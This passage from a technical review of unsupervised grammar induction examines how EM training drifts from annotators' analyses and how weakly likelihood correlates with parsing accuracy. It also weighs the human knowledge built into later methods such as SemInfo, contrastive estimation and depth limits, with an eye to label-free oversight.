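Here c is the old rule and c′ the new one, d is the distance between their locations, r is their relative position, and Z makes the weights for the locations add up to 1. Every extra unit of distance makes a match about 20 times less likely, so the meta-model mostly matches old rules with new ones nearby. It learns p(c′ | c, r), the probability of each type of replacement, from all the sentences together. Liang and Klein fit the meta-model with EM too, but its likelihood has no inferior local peaks. The fitted meta-model gives an expected count for each type of replacement, and the types with the highest counts summarize the changes EM made.

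Liang and Klein found that these changes consistently made the hidden structure more regular. If EM were only adding noise, we would expect the changes to have no common direction.

In the HMM, one such change affected nouns that modify other nouns, such as "stock-index". The Treebank tags these sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and EM moved them towards adjectives. EM also changed how rare states were used. One state began with only the symbol #, then filled up with proper nouns such as "Oct." and "Chapter", which, like #, come before numbers.

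In the PCFG, EM raised prepositional phrases from the noun to the verb. In "met the senator from Ohio", "from Ohio" belongs with "the senator", but the changed grammar tends to attach such phrases to the verb phrase, as if "from Ohio" described the meeting. Such changes can reinforce themselves, and raising in the first round encouraged more raising in the second. The grammar also began to analyse infinitives such as "to resign" as prepositional phrases, and this change grew stronger in the following round.

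In the DMV, the variance in the number of dependents per noun fell from 1.38 to 0.41. The cause is the same preference for single dependents that favours the chain analysis of DT JJ NN, and it affects verbs as well. In "will probably resign", the gold tree makes both "probably" and "resign" depend on "will". EM made adverbs like "probably" depend on the main verb instead. Since "will" needs a verb after it but the adverb is optional, "will" then nearly always has exactly one dependent on its right.

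All of this raises the likelihood because predictable choices take fewer bits to encode. A choice that goes each way half the time takes one bit on average, while a choice that goes one way nine times in ten takes only 0.47 bits. If EM can rearrange the hidden structure so that more of the model's choices are predictable, and the model still produces the same sentences, the likelihood goes up whether or not the new structure makes linguistic sense.

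### Text generated by the model

These experiments still leave open the possibility that EM drifts away from the correct answer on any data. The control is Liang and Klein's artificial text, which the models themselves generated and on which plain EM got about 90% of the tags right with the HMM. With the DMV it reached about 85%, again matching EM from a supervised start. When they trained the HMM on 500,000 artificial sentences, likelihood and accuracy rose together. (A perfect score is not available even to the true model, since it has to guess whenever a sentence has several plausible analyses.)

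The control keeps the algorithm, the objective and the model family the same and changes only the source of the text. So the drift on newspaper text must come mainly from the mismatch between the model and real language. With enough text generated by the model, the model's expected counts match the true counts, so the maximisation step leaves the parameters unchanged.

EM may also have been fitting accidents of a limited sample. Liang and Klein measured how far an HMM moved from the true parameters when EM started from a supervised estimate. With 50,000 artificial sentences, about as many as in the newspaper corpus, the probabilities differed by an average of between 0.008 and 0.016. With 500,000, the average was between 0.002 and 0.004. They give ranges because the hidden states have no fixed names, which makes the exact distance very hard to compute. Differences this small suggest that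 sampling accidents were a minor problem for the HMM. There is no comparable measurement for the PCFG, which had far fewer sentences. Search was part of the problem for the PCFG, because on artificial data EM from a uniform start did not catch up with EM from the supervised start.

In Carroll and Charniak's experiment, as in this control, the sentences came from a grammar within the learner's reach, but EM failed. The main difference may be the amount of text, since Carroll and Charniak had about 10,000 words. Liang and Klein claim that the likelihood surface can become smoother with more data as the noise averages out, but not that local peaks disappear. On real newspaper text, too, more sentences brought the uniformly started HMM closer to the one that began with gold tags. But EM had already made that second model less accurate, so better search was moving the first toward a flawed target.

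### Annotation as a convention

Gold annotation is partly a matter of convention, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from analyses that differ from the annotators' without being wrong. In "Mary met the senator", one defensible choice of head halved a parser's score.

The noun modifiers illustrate the objection well. Liang and Klein say that many of the HMM's first changes were attempts to resolve inconsistencies in the gold tags. If annotators tagged some of these words as nouns 60% of the time and as adjectives 40% of the time, with nothing in the sentences to predict which, a tagger that labeled them all nouns would score 60% on them, and one that labeled them all adjectives would score 40%. EM could therefore lower accuracy on these words by as much as 20 points by moving them all to adjectives, even though the new tagging would be more consistent than the annotators'.

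Some of the gold structure did not come directly from annotators. Liang and Klein's PCFG allows only two-way splits, so they had to convert the Treebank's flatter trees to binary ones. They derived the gold dependencies from the phrases with another set of rules. One common change in the PCFG regroups strings of proper nouns, where the "correct" brackets may come more from the conversion than from anyone's judgement about English. It is also debatable whether "will" or "resign" should be the head.

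Results also depend on how strictly the parser is scored. Human annotators often leave a phrase flat, so Pereira and Schabes counted a phrase as an error only if it conflicted with the Treebank. Under this lenient measure, their better grammar was not penalized for treating "the cheapest" as a phrase inside "the cheapest fare", an analysis they consider linguistically wrong. Yuret scored only links between content words, such as nouns and verbs, on the grounds that most people agree about those while even professional linguists argue about function words.

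But convention cannot explain all of these results. The raw grammar of Pereira and Schabes scored only 37% on the lenient measure, and it is hard to think of a linguistic theory in which "Francisco" forms a phrase with a full stop. Attaching "from Ohio" to the meeting instead of the senator changes what the sentence means. The pattern in the tagging experiments also does not seem to depend on one set of labels, since Elworthy found that it did not vary greatly between a British corpus with 134 tags and the Penn Treebank with 48.

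The objection also matters less when training starts from the correct analysis. A model trained from scratch could reasonably settle on a different convention, because it never had access to the annotators'. Merialdo's best tagger had already learned the annotators' convention, and its tags matched theirs 97% of the time. EM then moved it to a different scheme because that scheme predicted the words better. A neutral linguist might not mind, but a designer who wanted the original tags has lost some of them. In label-free oversight the designer wants correct answers, and a departure from those is usually a mistake.

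Liang and Klein do not break down the fall in accuracy in their experiments, so how much of that fall was real error is unknown. The raw drop probably overstates the real error.

### From gold starts to pretrained models

In principle, we can test any label-free objective this way, by starting with a model known to be accurate, optimising the objective and tracking accuracy. If accuracy falls, the objective scores some worse model at least as high as the accurate one. This is strong evidence against the objective, but it doesn't prove that the highest-scoring model is bad, because EM stops at a local peak even from a gold start. If accuracy holds steady, we learn only that training preserves a good model, and it might still fail to find one from a different starting point.

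A pretrained language model falls somewhere between an uninformed start and a gold start. It may be more like Merialdo's tagger with 100 labelled sentences, which was already fairly accurate, improved for three rounds and then got worse. The comparison is loose, however, because the tagging models got the intended structure from annotation, and training on likelihood then eroded it. If a pretrained language model represents which statements are true, it probably learned to do so largely by predicting text, so more training on prediction has no obvious tendency to remove that representation. Training on consistency or on agreement among samples may not preserve it, because those objectives did not produce it. Whether they preserve it has to be tested on language models, since experiments on taggers and parsers cannot answer the question.

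The tagging experiments raise the practical problem of when to stop training. Merialdo recommends checking the tagger against held-out hand-tagged text after every round and stopping as soon as accuracy falls. Elworthy looked for a signal that needs no tags. In preliminary tests, perplexity (a measure of how undecided the model is) and the average probability of the model's hypotheses both gave some indication of whether training had converged, but neither correlated strongly with accuracy. The KL divergence between the old and new models was no better. Elworthy concluded that there may be no way to predict accuracy without information from outside the model and the corpus. A few hundred hand-tagged sentences would provide that information for a tagger, but nobody can write the equivalent for a task that people cannot grade.

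## Correlations between likelihood and accuracy across training runs

A gold-start experiment tracks how training changes one good model. Other studies compare many models, usually trained from different starting points, to see whether those that assign the text a higher likelihood also parse it more accurately. The correlation coefficient, r, summarises how closely likelihood and accuracy rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

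The correlation between likelihood and accuracy matters in practice because different random starts lead to different grammars, and someone without a treebank has to choose among them, most obviously by likelihood. Likelihood could be a good way to pick the best of a hundred mediocre grammars even if further training on it would make an excellent grammar worse, so these studies and the gold-start experiments test different things.

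*Efficiency, Robustness, and Accuracy in Picky Chart Parsing* compares the probabilities that a parser gave to correct and incorrect trees for individual sentences, and finds no way to tell them apart. Some correct trees had probabilities around 10⁻² and others around 10⁻¹⁰. According to the paper, the training corpus may have been too small to give meaningful probabilities. Sentence length also distorts the comparison, since a long sentence gets a low probability even when the parser analyses it perfectly. A fairer test compares several models on the same sentence.

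### Early reports of a weak correlation

Smith (2006), in *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language*, generated 100 untrained versions of the DMV with random probabilities and evaluated them on newspaper sentences of at most ten words, reduced to their part-of-speech tags. The correlation between likelihood and the share of words attached to the right head was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.31. The correlation was 0.05 when Smith ignored the direction of each link, so that a parser got credit for joining the right two words whichever it made the head.

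Of the 100 models, the one with the highest likelihood attached 21.9% of words correctly, and the one that did best on a development set of 531 annotated sentences attached 31.9% correctly. Both did worse than simply attaching every word to its right-hand neighbour, which gets 39.5% right.

Untrained grammars are a rather weak test of whether likelihood correlates with accuracy, because they all fit the text badly. Smith allows that a correlation might appear if he included more models with higher likelihood. But he reports that after EM, when likelihood is much higher, accuracy tends to be high and is still not well correlated with likelihood.

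He also ran EM to convergence from three deliberate starting points. Cross-entropy here is in bits per sentence, and lower is better:

| Starting point | Cross-entropy, before and after EM | Words attached to the right head | Links correct, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trees weighted equally | 30.60 → 26.07 | 31.0% → 22.7% | 55.4% → 59.0% |
| Mild preference for short links | 30.64 → 26.07 | 27.4% → 22.7% | 54.3% → 58.9% |
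| Strong preference for short links | 30.95 → 25.15 | 32.2% → 41.6% | 53.2% → 62.2% |

In two of the three runs, EM raised the likelihood but made the parser worse at finding heads. Among the finished models, however, the one with the highest likelihood was also the best parser. Two of the runs ended in nearly the same place, so this effectively compares only two results. The run that ended with the highest likelihood was not the one that had the highest before training.

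Later papers sometimes treat these two relations as one. Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Depth-bounding is effective*, cite three works for the claim that likelihood has little or no correlation with accuracy once training has converged: Smith's thesis, a 2009 chapter by Liang, Jordan and Klein, and Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater (2007), in *Bayesian Inference for PCFGs via Markov chain Monte Carlo*. But the evidence from Johnson and colleagues comes from a gold start. They began with treebank parses, continued training on the sentences alone, and saw accuracy fall and likelihood rise at every iteration. The same happened with a Bayesian method that samples trees and grammars instead of searching for a single best grammar. They conclude that simple PCFGs are poor models of English and that the search is not the problem. This agrees with the other gold starts, but it does not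 show how to choose between two finished grammars.

### Sixty trained grammars

Jin and colleagues found a clearer correlation between likelihood and parsing accuracy at convergence, 0.39 (p = 0.007). They trained 60 PCFGs on Wall Street Journal sentences of up to 20 words. In 20 runs, a grammar could embed one phrase in the middle of another up to two levels deep. Another 20 runs allowed three levels, and the last 20 had no limit. The researchers call likelihood "noisy and unreliable" but good enough for preliminary model selection.

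That description seems fair. If the points form a roughly bell-shaped cloud, a correlation of 0.39 means that, of two runs, the one with the higher likelihood is also the better parser about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Picking the run with the highest likelihood out of ten would improve accuracy by about 0.6 standard deviations over picking at random, while using gold trees to pick the most accurate run would improve it by about 1.5.

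Some of the correlation may come from differences between the settings. Grammars limited to two levels parsed significantly better than unlimited ones. If they also tended to fit the text better, the pooled runs would show a correlation even if likelihood did not predict accuracy among the 20 runs at any one setting. Jin and colleagues do not report a separate correlation for each of the three settings.

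Their own method relies on likelihood as little as possible. They took the ten likeliest runs at the two-level setting and combined their trees, splitting each stretch of words at the point with the most support across the runs. The combined parser reached an F1 of 65.38, compared with 63.40 for the best single run, which they needed gold trees to identify. Leaving that run out of the combination lowered the result only to 65.29, so likelihood was needed only to exclude the worst runs. The gain came entirely from precision, partly because the method left some three- and four-word phrases flat when the runs' trees did not clearly favor one split, as the Penn Treebank often does with noun phrases.

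### Whole models and single sentences

The most detailed study is *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024). They used five recent kinds of PCFG in which a neural network supplies the rule probabilities. For each kind, they trained eight models for 30,000 steps to maximize likelihood, changing only the random seed.

The sentence-level test ranked the eight models twice for each sentence in the English validation set, by the likelihood each gave the sentence and by the F1 of its tree. Averaged over all the sentences, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.007 to 0.108 across the five kinds of PCFG. Knowing which of two models gave a sentence the higher likelihood therefore tells us almost nothing about which parsed it better. The result was much the same after 10,000 and 20,000 steps.

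For the corpus-level test, Chen and colleagues averaged likelihood and F1 over the whole validation set and compared saved copies of the models from the same stretch of training. The correlation was strong early in training. It then dropped below 0.4 for the plain neural PCFG and also fell quickly for the other types of model. They think this explains why training on likelihood works at all. Likelihood can be used to tell a reasonable parser from very poor ones, but it doesn't help in choosing among reasonable ones.

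Averaging over many sentences can make likelihood useful for ranking models even when it is a poor guide to accuracy on individual sentences. Suppose a model's general quality accounts for 2% of the variation in a sentence's likelihood and 2% of the variation in its F1, and everything else is noise specific to the sentence. The sentence-level correlation is then 0.02. Over 1,000 sentences most of the noise cancels, and the correlation between the models' average likelihood and average F1 is about 0.95.

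The same distinction applies to label-free oversight. A developer might use a label-free score to choose between two versions of a model, or to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Even if the score worked for choosing versions, that would not show that it can pick out good answers.

### A score based on paraphrase

Chen and colleagues propose a different objective called SemInfo, short for semantic information. They reason that a phrase carries part of a sentence's meaning, so it should tend to stay intact when someone rewords the sentence. For example, "Mary met the senator" might become "The senator was met by Mary" or "It was Mary who met the senator", and both versions keep the phrase "the senator".

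To compute the score, they collect many paraphrases of a sentence x. They then look for maximal substrings, which are stretches of words that the sentence and a paraphrase share and that do not sit inside a longer shared stretch. Without this condition, every paraphrase containing "met the senator" would also count in favour of "the senator". The score of a tree t is a sum over its phrases s:

SemInfo(t, x) ∝ Σ_s F(s) × log( |D| / n(s) )

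F(s) is how often s appears as a maximal substring among the paraphrases, |D| is the number of sentences in the corpus, and n(s) is the number of those sentences that share s with x as a maximal substring. The logarithm lowers the score of substrings that appear in many sentences, such as "of the". Search engines have long used the same formula to find a document's keywords.

Here is an example with made-up counts. In ten paraphrases, "the senator" is a maximal substring six times, "met the senator" three times and "Mary met" twice. In a corpus of 40,000 sentences, n is 40 for "the senator" and 4 for each of the others. The three stretches then score 41, 28 and 18. The gold tree contains "the senator" and "met the senator", for a total of 69, while the rival tree with "Mary met" and "the senator" gets 60. (The real method also dampens high counts.)

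Chen and colleagues trained new grammars with this score. The grammar samples trees for a sentence, and training makes a tree more probable if its SemInfo is above average and less probable if it is below. The English results were:

| Kind of PCFG | Sentence-level correlation of likelihood with F1 | Sentence-level correlation of SemInfo with F1 | F1 after training on likelihood | F1 after training with SemInfo |
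|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | −0.007 | 0.63 | 50.96 | 64.45 |
| Compound | 0.022 | 0.65 | 53.75 | 65.74 |
| TN | 0.108 | 0.64 | 53.37 | 66.55 |
| Simple neural | 0.010 | 0.93 | 58.19 | 67.15 |
| Simple compound | −0.001 | 0.64 | 49.42 | 67.27 |

Across English, Chinese, French and German, F1 rose by an average of 7.85 points, and the improvement was significant for 17 of the 20 combinations of grammar and language. In a separate English experiment, two of the five kinds of grammar scored between 69 and 75 when trained on gold trees, so SemInfo closes much of the gap with supervised training. SemInfo's corpus-level correlation with F1 stayed above 0.75 throughout training for four of the five kinds. For the simple compound PCFG, it weakened late in training, as the correlation between likelihood and F1 had.

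The new objective keeps the likelihood term and adds SemInfo, along with a term that discourages the grammar from committing to one tree too soon. Chen and colleagues report that likelihood made training much more stable, perhaps because it is informative in the early stages. So the experiment shows that adding SemInfo helps, but not that SemInfo could replace likelihood.

The tree with the highest SemInfo is not reliably the best one. Chen and colleagues also built a parser with no grammar, which outputs the tree with the highest SemInfo. In English it reached 58.28, about as good as the best grammar trained on likelihood alone but six to nine points below the grammars trained with SemInfo. They infer that SemInfo is noisy and that learning a grammar filters out some of the noise. A correlation of 0.63 among models that were not trained to raise SemInfo is therefore a limited guide to what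 happens when SemInfo is maximised. A higher correlation also did not predict a larger gain from training with SemInfo. The simple neural PCFG had by far the highest correlation and the smallest gain in English, though it also started from the highest score.

### Where the information comes from

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, produced the paraphrases for about five dollars. The method is still unsupervised in the sense that nobody drew parse trees, but it uses a great deal of information that the sentences do not contain.

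Part of that information is in the prompts, which instruct the model to put the sentence into the passive, move a phrase to the front, shift a heavy noun phrase, form a cleft ("It was Mary who ...") and shuffle the phrases, while keeping the original words. Linguists use several of these operations to test whether a string of words is a phrase. The prompts therefore apply linguists' tests to every sentence, although the scoring formula uses only substrings and counts.

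The rest comes from the language model, which has to be able to carry out the operations. It was trained on far more text than the treebank's sentences, and probably on human feedback as well. Its paraphrases revealed much more about phrases than the trees it produced when asked for them directly. GPT-4o-mini scored only 36.16 when told to bracket English sentences, slightly less than the 38.4 of a parser that always branches to the right.

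The method doesn't need an especially strong paraphrasing model. With paraphrases from the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the neural PCFG still reached 59.01 in English, eight points more than with likelihood alone. Weaker paraphrases lowered the trained grammar's accuracy less than the grammarless parser's. Between the best and worst paraphrasing models, the grammar's score fell by about 8 points and the parser's by 16.

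### Why a correlation can mislead

A weak correlation at the end of training may only mean that the models have become alike. Suppose likelihood and accuracy have a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of models. If the spread of likelihoods then shrinks to a quarter of what it was while the underlying relation stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.32. Chen and colleagues' training curves fit this explanation, since their eight models have similar likelihoods. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (2018) describes an extreme case within a single run. It takes its final trees from the likeliest iteration after convergence, but reports that accuracy by then hardly differs between iterations.

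Someone choosing among eight finished models doesn't need to know why likelihood has stopped being informative. SemInfo still ranked most of the same models well, so the models did differ in accuracy. But the low correlation does not show that raising likelihood further would reduce accuracy. Showing that would require a run in which accuracy falls while likelihood rises, a pattern that label-free reinforcement learning can also produce. Nor does a low correlation show whether the models reached equally likely grammars with different trees or stopped at different local maxima of likelihood.

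The strong early correlation needs similar caution. Chen and colleagues group the saved copies by stage, and one stage might run from step 1,000 to step 10,000. Likelihood and accuracy both tend to rise over that period, so later copies will score higher on both even if likelihood cannot rank eight models saved at the same step by accuracy. Copies from one run also share a random seed and most of their history, so a hundred copies from eight runs are much closer to eight independent observations than to a hundred.

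Calculating any of these correlations requires gold trees, which could instead be used to choose among the trained models directly. Smith found that this takes surprisingly few annotated sentences and works far better than choosing by the training objective. Without gold trees for a language, one would have to assume that a correlation measured in another language also holds there. Chen and colleagues give correlations only for English, where adding SemInfo gained 13.09 points on average. In German it gained 4.92, and every trained grammar did worse than the parser that uses no grammar.

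## The human knowledge in methods that improved grammar induction

Like SemInfo, most earlier methods that beat plain EM used information that is not in the sentences. How much they needed matters because people may not know what right answers look like on a hard task.

### What the DMV started with

As far as Klein and Manning knew, the DMV was the first published system to find dependencies better than a rule that links adjacent words. On newspaper sentences of at most ten words, it attached 43.2% of words to the correct head. Attaching each word to its left-hand neighbour got 33.6%, and random trees got 30.1%. But attaching each word to its right-hand neighbour got 39.5% in Smith's tests on similar sentences, so the DMV's lead is about 10 points or about 4, depending on which neighbour the rule uses. Someone without gold trees would not know which to choose.

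Klein and Manning gave the learner three kinds of help. One was a hand-designed guess about the trees, from which they started EM. In this guess, every word takes the same number of dependents, and nearby words are more likely to be chosen, with weights inversely proportional to their distance plus a constant. If the constant is 1, the possible dependents of "senator" in "Mary met the senator" have weights of 1/2 for "the", 1/3 for "met" and 1/4 for "Mary". Klein and Manning call this starting point "somewhat ad-hoc" and say it pointed the model roughly towards the kind of structure linguists expect. The choice of starting point can matter a great deal, as it did in Smith's three runs of the same model.

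The learner also took the treebank's part-of-speech tags as input instead of words. Klein and Manning describe an earlier model, by Mark Paskin, that learned from more than 30 million words of raw newswire. It got 39.7% of links right, ignoring direction, compared with 41.7% for random trees. The model linked words that occur together because of their topic, such as "congress" and "bill", whether or not they are syntactically related. A similar model that used tags got 44.7%. Some of the accuracy therefore came from the tags, all of which a person had assigned or checked.

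Finally, the DMV's lead over the adjacent-word rule was larger with the ten-word limit. When direction didn't count, the DMV led by 7.0 points on short sentences (63.7% to 56.7%) but by only 1.2 points on sentences of all lengths (54.4% to 53.2%).

### Choosing which sentences count as bad

EM makes the observed sentences more probable at the expense of all other possible sentences. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, let the designer decide where the probability should come from. For each sentence x, the designer defines a neighbourhood N(x), which contains x and a set of altered versions of it. Training then maximises

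Π_i p(x_i | θ) / Σ_{x′ ∈ N(x_i)} p(x′ | θ)

where each p is still a sum over hidden structures. Suppose the altered versions swap two adjacent words. "Mary met the senator" then competes with "met Mary the senator", "Mary the met senator" and "Mary met senator the". If the model gives the original a probability of 0.004 and the others 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the score is 0.4. Doubling all four probabilities would double the likelihood of the sentence but leave the score at 0.4. Since all four versions contain the same words, the model can only improve by getting better at word order.

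Smith and Eisner tested this on tagging, with 96,000 words of untagged newspaper text and a dictionary of each word's possible tags. Guessing at random from the dictionary got 35.1% of the ambiguous words right. The results depended heavily on the neighbourhood:

| What the observed sentence competes with | Ambiguous words tagged correctly |
|---|---|
| Any sequence of the same length | 78.9% |
| Versions with one word deleted or two adjacent words swapped | 75.2% |
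| Versions with two adjacent words swapped | 74.7% |
| Everything (plain EM) | 60.9% |
| Versions with one word deleted | 59.9% |
| Versions with a run of words deleted | 57.3% |

Deletion works badly because the shortened sentence is often still grammatical. "Mary met the old senator" is a good sentence without "old", so training the model to reject the shorter version teaches it nothing useful about syntax. Yet Smith and Eisner introduce the method by arguing that both deletions and swaps tend to ruin a sentence. In their own six-word example, a random deletion leaves a grammatical sentence one time in three, while no swap does. A careful reader could notice this without tagged text, but gold tags were needed to show that the choice made a difference of about 15 points.

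The dictionary was important too. In an experiment with 24,000 words, Smith and Eisner removed from the dictionary all words that occurred fewer than three times, so those words could take any tag. Accuracy on all words fell from 87.8% to 62.8% for the same-length neighbourhood, and from 90.4% to 71.7% for swaps. Knowing what makes a sentence bad can partly make up for knowing less about the tags.

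Smith and Eisner, in *Guiding Unsupervised Grammar Induction Using Contrastive Estimation*, apply the method to dependency trees and report that it far outperforms EM at matching human annotation. They treat matching a linguist's trees as one task among several. A grammar that restores missing punctuation well might still look strange to a linguist. They argue that a learner needs guidance towards the linguist's trees, as it would for any other task, and that the choice of objective can provide that guidance.

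### Constraints on the shape of a tree

Other researchers kept likelihood as the training objective but restricted or reweighted the trees. Smith and Eisner, in *Annealing Structural Bias in Multilingual Weighted Grammar Induction*, built a preference for short attachments into the DMV, so that it influenced training as well as the starting point. This improved accuracy, and gradually changing the strength of the preference during training improved it further.

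*Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction*, by Naseem, Chen and colleagues, makes the most explicit use of linguistics. They wrote one list of dependencies that are common across languages, each between two syntactic categories, and required a minimum proportion of the dependencies in the model's expected trees to match it. Suppose the list includes nouns governing determiners and adjectives. Both dependencies in the intended tree for "the old senator" match the list, but only one of the two in the chain does, because the chain makes "the" depend on "old". On a text made up of such phrases, a minimum of 80% would force the model away from the chain, even though the chain fits the text perfectly. Naseem and colleagues report better parsing in a range of languages. However, the list refers to categories, so the learner also needs to know which words are nouns.

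A limit on centre-embedding is less specific. "The senator the lawyer advised resigned" has one clause inside another, and most people can follow it. "The senator the lawyer Mary met advised resigned" adds a level and is much harder to follow. A parser reading left to right has to store another unfinished piece of the tree for each level, so the limit can be stated as a limit on memory. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* claims to assume no strong linguistic universals apart from limits on working memory. Noji and Mark Johnson had applied a similar limit to dependency trees, but they also used part-of-speech tags and constrained the root of the sentence.

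Jin and colleagues tested the depth limit by running the same system with and without it. Their program learns an unlimited grammar, sets the probability of any expansion that would go too deep to zero, and rescales the rest. Two-level grammars did better than unlimited ones (p = 0.017), mainly because fewer runs produced mediocre grammars, since the best runs with and without the limit were about equally good. Even without the limit, the learned grammars used mostly two-level trees. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the limit reflects a real tendency in language and isn't just a preference of the annotators. It also suggests that they could have found the two-level limit without gold trees, although they tuned it on annotated sentences.

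Their model also has a sparse prior, like the Bayesian model by Johnson and colleagues that it builds on. Before training, this prior makes a category with a few common rules more plausible than one that uses all its possible rules equally. A number, β, sets the prior's strength, and smaller values favour sparser grammars. If a category had only two possible rules, the value Jin and colleagues used, 0.2, would make a 99-to-1 split about 13 times as plausible as an even split. They do not compare this with a flatter prior, so the gain from sparsity alone is unclear. A sparse prior does not fix a bad objective, since Johnson and colleagues saw accuracy fall from a gold start with a Bayesian method too.

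Punctuation is another source of constraints. CCL and UPPARSE, two older parsers that Jin and colleagues use for comparison, treat punctuation marks as boundaries between phrases. The punctuation comes from the people who wrote the text, so it requires no extra annotation. Another common technique is to train on the shortest sentences first and then add longer ones, because short sentences have far fewer possible trees. Carroll and Charniak's program did this in 1992 and still learned a very poor grammar.

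*Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (Cao, Kitaev and Klein, 2020) builds a parser from the tests linguists use to identify phrases. One test replaces a string of words with a pronoun. In "Mary met the senator", replacing "the senator" gives "Mary met her", which is grammatical, so "the senator" is probably a phrase. Replacing "Mary met" gives "it the senator", which is ungrammatical, so "Mary met" probably isn't one. Cao and colleagues wrote a set of such transformations and used a neural model, trained without labels, to judge whether the results were grammatical. The parser picks the tree whose phrases score best on these tests. After further training, it reached an F1 of 62.8, 7.6 points above the previous best published result. The parser learned without annotated trees, but the transformations supplied a good part of what an introductory syntax course teaches.

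### A decoder that leans to the right

All of these constraints were deliberate. Some later results also depended on a preference that researchers had apparently overlooked.

In 2018 and 2019, several groups extracted trees from neural networks that had learned only to predict words. They gave each word a score, such as the amount of stored information the network discarded on reaching it, on the theory that the network discards more when a larger phrase ends. A simple procedure, the decoder, then turned the scores into a tree by splitting the sentence just before the highest-scoring word and repeating this within each part. If the highest-scoring word came first in its part, the decoder split just after it instead.

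Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, show that this procedure cannot produce every tree. For example, it cannot produce [[the senator] [[met Mary] yesterday]], a reasonable analysis of "the senator met Mary yesterday". To separate "the senator" from the rest, the decoder has to give "met" the highest score. "Met" then also has the highest score within "met Mary yesterday", so the next split separates it from "Mary yesterday". The decoder can reach 13 of the 14 trees for five words and 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten, and the share falls further as sentences get longer.

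The procedure also favours right-branching trees, which are common in English. If the words in "the old senator" are scored at random, each is equally likely to score highest. The decoder groups "old senator" if the highest score falls on "the" or "old", and "the old" only if it falls on "senator". In a sentence of any length, random scores are twice as likely to produce a given phrase at the right end as the corresponding phrase at the left.

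On the standard test set, Dyer and colleagues estimate an F1 of 19.9 for this decoder with random scores, 18.3 for trees drawn uniformly at random, and 16.8 for the decoder's mirror image. With scores from an ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network with no special mechanism for syntax, the decoder reached 47.0, close to the 47.7 of a network designed to represent phrases. The mirror-image decoder reached 33.8 with scores from the same LSTM.

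That 13-point difference probably overstates the bias. Mirroring the decoder also moves each high-scoring word from the beginning of one phrase to the end of the one before it, which may be the wrong way to read the scores. The 3-point difference with random scores is a cleaner measure, although a small bias could have a larger effect when the scores are informative. The bias is avoidable, since *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) finds a clear rightward bias in one decoding algorithm and almost none in two others.

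### Gold trees used for tuning

A more direct route for human knowledge is to adjust an unsupervised parser until it scores well on annotated sentences. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, point out that many recent parsers had used the gold trees of a 1,700-sentence development set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They tuned four neural parsers with different numbers of gold trees. With no trees, they used each parser's own training loss or a related measure. They then trained an ordinary supervised parser on the same few trees. These are the F1 scores:

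| Parser | No gold trees | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, tuned | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, tuned | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, tuned | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised parser with extra steps | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

Tuning on 15 trees moves ON-LSTM, the network designed to represent phrases, from last place to first. More trees hardly help any of the four unsupervised parsers, presumably because tuning only picks one setting from a limited number. Picking the best of 100 settings uses fewer than seven bits of information, however many trees there are. Training on the trees can extract much more. With 55 trees, the supervised parser beats all four, and with 1,700 it beats them by about 30 points.

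Two extra steps let the supervised parser outperform the unsupervised parsers even with only 15 labeled trees. Shi and colleagues created more training sentences by swapping phrases between trees, whether or not the results were grammatical, and then retrained the parser several times on its own output. They recommend that researchers either tune unsupervised parsers without any labels, or use as few labels as possible and compare the result with a supervised parser trained on the same labels.

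They also found that vocabulary size, which few people had thought of as a design choice, had a large effect on results. The compound PCFG scored much lower in their experiments than in its original paper. The only major difference was that its designers had kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a single symbol, whereas Shi and colleagues kept about 35,000. Nearly 80% of the word occurrences outside the smaller vocabulary are nouns or adjectives, so replacing them with one symbol gives the learner something like a rough part-of-speech tag, even though it looks like ordinary preprocessing.

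### What would remain without a treebank

The knowledge in these methods is of three kinds. General constraints describe what trees are like and can be stated without looking at any labels, such as a limit on memory. Choices tuned on gold scores are settings that someone picked because they did well against annotated text. Labels under another name are annotations of something other than the trees, such as gold tags, which still contain much of the linguist's analysis. Many methods combine them:

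| Method | Gain, and over what | What people supplied | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | 43.2% of heads correct, compared with 33.6% for left-hand neighbours | Short-link start and ten-word limit | General constraint |
| | | Gold tags | Labels under another name |
| Contrastive estimation with swaps | 74.7% of ambiguous words correct, compared with 60.9% for EM | The choice of bad sentences | General constraint |
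| | | Tag dictionary | Labels under another name |
| Built-in preference for short links | An improvement over the DMV trained with EM | Expectation that links are short | General constraint |
| Universal rules | Better parsing in a range of languages | List of typical dependencies | General constraint |
| Sparse prior | No separate figure | Expectation that each category uses few rules | General constraint |
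| | | Strength of 0.2 | Tuned on annotated text |
| Punctuation as boundaries | No separate figure | Expectation that phrases stop at punctuation | General constraint |
| Short sentences first | No separate figure | Order of training | General constraint |
| Depth limit | Better than no limit over 20 runs each | Limit on memory | General constraint |
| | | Limit of two levels | Tuned on gold scores |
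| Constituency tests | F1 of 62.8, 7.6 points above the previous best | Linguists' transformations | General constraint |
| Right-leaning decoder | F1 of 47.0, compared with 33.8 for its mirror image | A preference that suits English | General constraint, unstated |
| Tuning ON-LSTM | F1 of 51.5, compared with 39.0 without labels | 15 gold trees | Tuned on gold scores |

The gains aren't comparable with each other, because they use different measures, texts and baselines.

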